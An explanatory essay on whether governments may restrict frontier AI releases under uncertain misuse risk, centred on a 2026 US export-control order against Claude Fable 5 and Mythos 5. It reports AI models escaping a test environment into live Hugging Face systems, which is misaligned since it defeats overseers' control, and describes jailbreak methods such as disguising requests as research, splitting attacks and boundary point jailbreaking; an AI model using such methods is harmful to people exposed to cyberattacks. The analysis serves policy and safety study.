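# Government intervention in frontier AI deployment when the potential for misuse is uncertain

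## The argument and the terms it uses

Government intervention in frontier AI deployment is the use of state power to stop, delay or narrow the release of highly capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Deployment means making a model available to users, whether to the public or to a chosen group. Some frontier models could help people cause serious damage, although nobody can say with confidence how much. One view is that governments have the right and the duty to restrict such models before anyone has proved the danger. That view became a pressing policy issue in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline.

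### One finding, two uses

The search for software vulnerabilities illustrates the difficulty. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they searched for such flaws with a new Anthropic model. They put a program and its source code on a system isolated from the internet and gave the model a prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a bug report with a working exploit and the steps to reproduce it. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over the network. The maintainers used the finding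 to repair the system, but an attacker who obtained the same report first could have used it to bring down corporate networks.

This ability is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic did not set out to train it. According to Carlini and colleagues, it came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. By their account, a developer has no obvious way to build a tool for defenders without also building one for attackers.

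The wording of a request also doesn't settle which use the person has in mind. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which may come from the code's owner or from an attacker starting a break-in. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model does a meaningful part of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model does nearly all of the attack. The user's stated purpose is a poor guide to intent. In one of the paper's tests, three frontier models refused a request and then carried out the identical actions when the user changed only the preamble.

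How much a model's potential for misuse matters depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that *uplift studies* give some people an AI system and others a baseline, such as internet access alone, then compare how well each group performs a task. The same model can give very different uplift to different people. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model might have saved a skilled hacker some days of work, but it gave these engineers something they probably could not have produced at all. However, this is a developer's anecdote about its own product, and there was no comparison group.

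Developers try to keep the useful half of a dual-use capability and block the other half with safeguards, the measures they put around a model to prevent misuse. Training the model to refuse certain requests is one such measure, and monitoring its users is another. A third is the classifier, a smaller automated system that detects and blocks requests or outputs judged dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the OpenBSD example, sorts what its classifiers look for into three categories:

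- prohibited use, such as building computer worms, where Anthropic expects hardly any innocent requests
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, where some requests are innocent but an attacker could do significant harm
- dual use, such as detecting vulnerabilities, where innocent requests are frequent

Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses of generally released models with strong hacking skills and, in many or most cases, the high-risk uses. It would still mostly allow vulnerability detection.

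A model's safeguards are separate from its capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. The public could therefore use the model's stronger skills in those areas only to the extent that the safeguards failed.

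A jailbreak is a technique that makes a model's safeguards fail. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, such as one type of exploit, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Some jailbreaks are simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have got past filters on chemical and biological weapons by claiming a legitimate research purpose or using alternative terms. An attacker can also split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Tightening the filters has a drawback too. Linder and colleagues point out that the same safeguards that miss disguised attacks also block defenders doing legitimate work.

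### The six premises

A capability has *uncertain reach* when the evidence at hand cannot bound the harm it would enable. A *precautionary intervention* is a restriction that the state imposes before serious harm has occurred or anyone has shown it to be likely. The case for precautionary intervention against a model whose capability has uncertain reach can be put in six premises:

1. The capability could enable severe, hard-to-reverse harm to third parties.
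2. The evidence leaves open how far the capability reaches.
3. The state may restrict activities that impose such risks on others.
4. The state owes people protection from such risks.
5. When the possible harm is this severe, the state may act before proof.
6. A restriction would reduce the danger at acceptable cost and under a fair process.

Therefore the state has both the right and the duty to restrict the model's deployment, even though nobody has yet proved the danger.

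Removing a premise shows what it contributes. If premise 1 is false because the worst the model could do is minor or easy to undo, courts and insurers can deal with the damage afterwards. Reversibility therefore matters, and Linder and colleagues include it in their scale of harm, which runs from effects that a victim can fully reverse with little effort to sabotage of a hospital's backup power, which could kill people. The harm must also fall on third parties. If it fell only on people who chose to run the model, a restriction would need a paternalistic defence that the six premises do not supply.

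Premise 2 limits the argument to cases where the evidence doesn't settle how much harm the model would enable. That uncertainty alone gives no reason to restrict anything. But if the evidence showed that the model would enable a great deal of harm, the state could act on ordinary grounds and wouldn't need premise 5. If it showed that the model would enable very little, the state would have no case for intervening.

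A state without the authority in premise 3 could still warn the public, repair its own systems and pay for repairs to other people's, but it could not order a developer to hold a model back. If premise 3 held but premise 4 did not, the state would be allowed to intervene but not required to, so a government that looked at the evidence and decided not to intervene would not have failed anyone.

Premise 5 concerns timing. Proof that a model lets criminals break into hospitals may not arrive until they have broken into one. Waiting is riskiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Users can strip out the safeguards, and no later order can retrieve the copies. Premise 5 matters less when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can still withdraw access, although that cannot undo an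 attack that has already happened.

Premise 6 rules out bans that the first five premises would wrongly justify on their own. These include a ban that comes after rivals have released equally capable models, one that takes tools away from defenders while attackers find others, and one that officials aim at a single company without giving reasons.

Even if all six premises hold, whether they establish a *duty* depends on how one reads two of them. Premise 4 has to cover risks of unknown size. If the state owes protection only against established dangers, premise 5 permits it to act early but does not require it to. "Acceptable cost" in premise 6 has to include a comparison with the alternatives, since a state might discharge its duty by paying for faster software repairs, without intervening in the model's deployment.

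Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern what states may do and what they owe, while premises 1, 2 and 6 largely concern a particular model and a particular restriction. So a company can consistently ask for a law empowering the government to stop a dangerous deployment and still object when the government uses such a power on a model the company considers safe enough.

### Two neighbouring arguments

This argument differs from the case for restricting a capability already proved dangerous, which needs neither premise 2 nor premise 5 and leaves only the remedies and their drawbacks in dispute. The two are easily confused because a capability can be well established while the danger is not. Anthropic reported that external testers found Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack, without human help, on at least a small company network with weak security, but the simulated networks lacked many of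 the defences that real ones have. Such a test does not establish how much damage would follow if millions of people had the model.

Other people want to restrict AI for economic or political advantage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, recounts how a US national commission warned in 2021 that America had to win a global race in AI. To keep dual-use technology from China, the commission also discussed export controls, which require a government licence to transfer an item or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Such a restriction is meant to keep a capability from a rival, but it can leave that capability freely available at home, where criminals may also misuse it. The protective argument applies to misuse by anyone, and it would hold even if no country gained an edge.

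In practice the two motives mix. When Anthropic announced its programme for defenders in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it called the new hacking skills another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But wanting an advantage does not always lead people to favour restriction. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that winning the race requires frontier AI to spread quickly through the economy.

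### The restricted release of April 2026

Developers had acted on unproved dangers before 2026, but on a smaller scale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous knowledge of weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with two of its systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Customers still got the models in each case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required this decision, which was voluntary and did not bind other companies. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release models of similar power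 within six to 18 months, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI was preparing a comparable model for a small set of companies, and that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available, which makes the decision to withhold it look a little less dramatic. The question of who should decide on such a release was nonetheless now practical. Anthropic had already briefed the US cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. Ball, who opposes both nationalisation and a licensing agency, saw the model as both a weapon and ordinary business software, and thought that leaving the industry to itself was unlikely to work.

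Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. This was a staged release, in which vetted users get a model first and the developer widens access in steps. The eleven launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored this work but did not use its classifiers to block it, since a defender often needs to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real.

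Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous period in which attackers might gain more. Glasswing rests on this forecast and was meant to give defenders a head start on that period. The researchers compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security people had feared, but they later became a standard tool of defence.

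A head start helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws they find, and the early results were mixed. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the programme, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in those projects and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was early in the usual 90-day window for repairs, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

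On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this powerful, and it now expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It wrote that general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week after this announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public. In October it folded Project Glasswing into a wider scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

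## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government was still working out how to review such models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give officials access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department instead used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Nolan (2026), the US had never before used such controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The controls lasted 18 days.

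### One model in two releases

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained how the two versions' safeguards differ. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier detects one of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the Project Glasswing partners.

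Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it considered probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A user who narrowly evades the classifiers should therefore get answers only to harmless requests. The company also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. One external partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of tests. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably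 impossible.

### The warning and the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5, according to Nolan's account, which draws on several media reports. Amazon declined to discuss it. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the warning was not entirely Amazon's own initiative. The contact in the administration was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

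Officials spoke several times to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent him a letter on 12 June. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, quoted its terms. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every user, though its other models stayed available.

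The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic closed them to everyone because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that citizenship would also have been the wrong test, since lawful residents do not count as foreign persons.

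A cloud service is badly placed to make such distinctions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized both the order and how it was applied, pointed out that an account is tied to little more than an email address and an IP address. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes a further problem with business customers, which build models into internal tools and automated agents through which a foreign employee or contractor may use a model indirectly. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

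With more time, the company might have kept the models running for some customers whose staff it could check. But officials said they had already asked Amodei to repair or withdraw Fable 5, so a full shutdown of that model gave them roughly what they wanted. The shutdown also affected the UK, where hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the British MP Al Carns.

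### From the shutdown to the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials and that Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction. US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

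The Commerce Department partially approved Mythos 5's return on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model, and attached a list of approved organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the listed organisations and Anthropic no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees to use the model. Approving named organisations avoided the need to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model.

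Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. The company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first and continued to consult the government about its other partners, both US and foreign.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, described the bypass as a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to review a particular body of code for flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic objected that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer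 would essentially stop new frontier models from reaching the market.

When the controls ended, Anthropic published a fuller comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. On these results, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker no more help than tools already on the market.

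This comparison calls for caution. Anthropic ran it on its own product while it had a strong interest in the outcome. Its first statement described the bypass only as a way to find and fix flaws and did not mention the exploit code, although its April safety documentation for Mythos Preview had classed exploit writing as a high-risk use. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a skilled attacker might get more by developing the same technique.

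The government's case rests on that last possibility. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser and the administration's former AI czar, argued in a post on X on 13 June that the bypass breached the guardrails between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He compared Mythos to a cyberweapon and said that a bypass letting people operate one was hard to describe as anything but serious. An administration official also told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same national security risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level.

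Together these points form a reply to Anthropic's comparison. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose what Anthropic itself described as the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, whereas a gap in a weak model's safeguards exposes only weak capabilities. The Amazon demonstration showed the minimum the technique could do, and officials had no comparable evidence of how much more was possible. They also had reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, since Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company did badly. The warning came two days after launch, and British testers had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. Officials said they had asked Anthropic only to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they were willing to let the model return once the problem was dealt with.

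This case lacks evidence that the bypass reached any of the abilities that made Mythos unusual. Anthropic says it did not, and Lutnick gave no example in his letter. The official's remark about Mythos-level models explains why a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter more than one of GPT-5.5, but it does not establish that Amazon had found a serious one.

Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, had tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The same department issued the order, so CAISI's good opinion of the original safeguards would be awkward for the government. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of this opinion, without the test results. CAISI could also rate the safeguards highly overall and still want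 a particular gap closed.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks claimed that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request". Sacks said he believed all this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

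Unnamed officials gave a similar account. In a Politico report quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Politico also reported that Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision.

In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, so it neither confirmed nor denied refusing one. It called the affair a misunderstanding. According to Politico's account of the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, which fits what the company said publicly that evening.

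The two sides may therefore disagree less about what happened than about how to describe it. Anthropic probably could not have repaired the model that afternoon, since its eventual repair involved training an improved classifier. It could have withdrawn the model, since it switched both models off a few hours later. If officials offered the choice that Sacks describes, and Amodei spent the calls disputing the danger and left Fable 5 running, then he turned down the withdrawal, and the remaining disagreement is over whether he had good reason.

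Whether the request was reasonable also depends on what officials meant by a fix. No developer could have promised that Fable 5 would have no further jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said as much at launch. But Sacks wrote of "fixing the jailbreak issue", which sounds like a request to close the one gap that Amazon had found. Anthropic closed it within 18 days, which lends some support to Sacks's view that the request was reasonable, but less to a deadline measured in hours.

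### What officials handed over, and how much notice they gave

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. The company said that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. But Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis for the order, so it had enough information that evening to check the findings against other models. It did not have a written explanation of why officials considered the findings dangerous.

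According to Politico, officials believed that Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security problem and that Amodei's arguments did not change this. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, because officials could have had evidence that convinced them without giving it to the company in a form it could answer.

Accounts of the notice period are harder to compare. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Fortune (2026) placed the 90-minute deadline before the export controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treated it as the time allowed to comply with the letter itself. Anthropic did not give the figure in either of its statements. Officials spoke of hours of pleading. Both descriptions could be accurate if the calls began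 well before the ultimatum. Even in the account most favorable to the government, officials first raised the problem with Anthropic on the same Friday they shut the models down.

Anthropic says the US government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, but that claim rests on one unnamed source with a side in the dispute. If the claim is true, officials reversed themselves within three days, and Amazon's report is the most obvious reason.

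### The reasons on record

The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons on the day of the order, but Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter on 15 June and Bloomberg published it the next day. Lutnick cited the risk that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). He relied on export control powers that the department had never used in this way, and some experts doubted that they applied to a cloud service. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

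This stated reason differs from the jailbreak that Sacks and other officials described, but the two are compatible. A foreign service that got past Fable 5's safeguards could gain hacking help that Anthropic had meant to keep from it. Diversion also explains why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak alone cannot explain because Mythos 5's users already worked with the cyber safeguards lifted and did not need a bypass. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders had gained unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. Anthropic had also warned of attempts to copy its models' abilities through distillation.

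Semafor reported a more specific suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access. In one version of the report, the group used the bypass that Amazon discovered. Semafor attributed the claim to unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence the government had for it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak. Anthropic also blocks use of its products from inside China.

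Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing evidence in a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In twelve questions, they requested the facts behind the finding of a military intelligence risk, the technical evaluations, and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. They further asked when officials had first contacted the developer and whether they had given it a chance to fix the problem.

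Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave an official account of the decision at a House hearing in July. When a congresswoman asked him about Jassy's reported warning, he would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, he told her that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to another part of the department, CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

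Kessler's answer makes CAISI's findings more important. If CAISI judged before 12 June that the bypass was dangerous, the government had more than Amazon's claim to rely on. If CAISI had found the safeguards extraordinarily strong by then, the order went against the government's own experts. Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded, and Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached the view that Anthropic reported. An outsider would need Amazon's report and CAISI's dated assessment to tell which happened. Those documents might also show how far the bypass could reach, but only a record of the Friday calls could show what Amodei turned down.

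### The terms of the return

Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to close the gap. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure does not measure resistance to other techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The government secured a real change, but if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the change mainly blocks help that people can get elsewhere.

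Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both before broad release.
- When it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will quickly notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also show them its threat intelligence reports before publication.
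- It will set up teams to work on the government's security research priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power for official testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is uncertain how far these promises were concessions. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing cooperation and new proposals, and it had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Lutnick gave more general reasons in two public remarks and did not tie the decision to a particular promise in either. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). When he announced the withdrawal of the controls, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump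 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Anthropic did not announce any system for checking users' nationality, and Fable 5 went back to customers around the world, so foreign access itself does not seem to have been the obstacle for that model. Officials more likely feared what foreign users could do with a bypass and were satisfied once Anthropic had blocked the known one, though the company may have given assurances that neither side made public.

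The government lifted the controls but kept the option of reimposing them. During the June dispute, an official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos threshold would need to go through the government before release. At the July hearing, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked whether officials could compel the next developer to come forward under a framework that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

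## What is uncertain about a dual-use capability

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much further Amazon's technique could reach, and neither published evidence that could settle the question. Such disputes bear on premise 1, that the capability could enable severe harm, and premise 2, that the evidence does not establish how far it reaches.

Premise 1 requires only a credible route to severe harm, and such a route now exists in hacking outside the laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. In July 2026,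 OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This kind of harm is hard to reverse because nobody can take back stolen data.

Neither incident was a catastrophe. The espionage campaign got into only a few of its targets. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also suspect that some developers' warnings about dangerous models serve as publicity for companies that need enormous investment. The evidence therefore supports premise 1 for theft and disruption. For a long power grid failure or an engineered epidemic, the support comes from plausible routes to harm rather than past events.

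### Five unknowns

Premise 2 is harder to assess, because "uncertain reach" combines five unknowns:

- what the model can do when a skilled user draws out its full ability
- how well its safeguards hold against people who try to get past them
- how much uplift it gives over the tools people already have
- whether success in a test carries over to real attacks
- how quickly defenders adapt

Evidence about a model's safeguards may reveal nothing about its underlying ability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multistage hacking operations under three sets of safeguards, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, so those attempts gave no evidence of how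 well the model could hack. Under the looser settings for verified defenders, the model completed four. Under the settings for authorised attack testers, the classifiers blocked nothing and the model completed 34.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they do not. A government deciding about a new model faces mostly uncertainty, because nobody has a long record of similar releases from which to estimate how often they end badly. Testing can turn some of this uncertainty into something closer to risk. Evaluators can run the same attack a hundred times to estimate how often it works, but they can't repeat a release to estimate how often it leads to disaster.

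### What the model can do

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute reported that a model had completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and later reported six of ten.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well, is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. The apparent doubling from three successes to six might therefore be due to chance. If the true rate were 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

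In July 2026, the institute and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack once in ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. With so few runs, the average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete attacks, because it includes progress made in unfinished runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

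More runs would reduce the role of luck at little cost. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a cost of about £65 for an early-2026 model to make one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company, so 100 runs would cost about £6,500.

It is harder to know whether the evaluators saw the model's best performance. The attackers in the espionage campaign built software around a commercial agent to organise its work, and a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with that sort of help or with more computing time. A failed test may therefore show only that the evaluators did not find the right way to ask. Successful tests establish a minimum for the model's ability, which better tools and bigger budgets can raise, but no test can establish a maximum.

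### How well the safeguards hold

At best, people testing a model's safeguards can report that every attempt to break them failed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the failures. When *n* is large, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

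After 1,000 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 230 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

In a similar test, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. None met this standard on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 0.3% of attacks randomly assembled this way would be universal jailbreaks of either model.

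This bound applies only to attacks assembled in the same way, and a success rate from random attacks can badly understate what a skilled person would achieve. For the other two models, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 expert-guided attacks produced another 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An expert-guided attack was therefore about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini.

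Hours of adversarial testing are even further from independent attempts, so the 1,000 hours of outside testing before Fable 5's launch can't be used as *n* in the formula. Because testers read the same literature and try the same tricks, many of their failures repeat one another and add little evidence.

Attackers also learn from their failures. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes a method called boundary point jailbreaking. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until only some get past the safeguards, then changes the attack text to raise the share that gets through. The attacker gradually removes the distortions while keeping that share high, until the prompts read normally and still get through. Each attempt makes the next more likely to succeed, whereas the 3/*n* rule assumes a constant chance. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide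 Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse can also weaken over a long attack.

A failed search for a jailbreak is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was more likely to find one. If officials initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak within criminals' reach, and a search that would find such a jailbreak 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. Developers can estimate how thorough a search is by planting a known weakness and seeing whether the testers find it.

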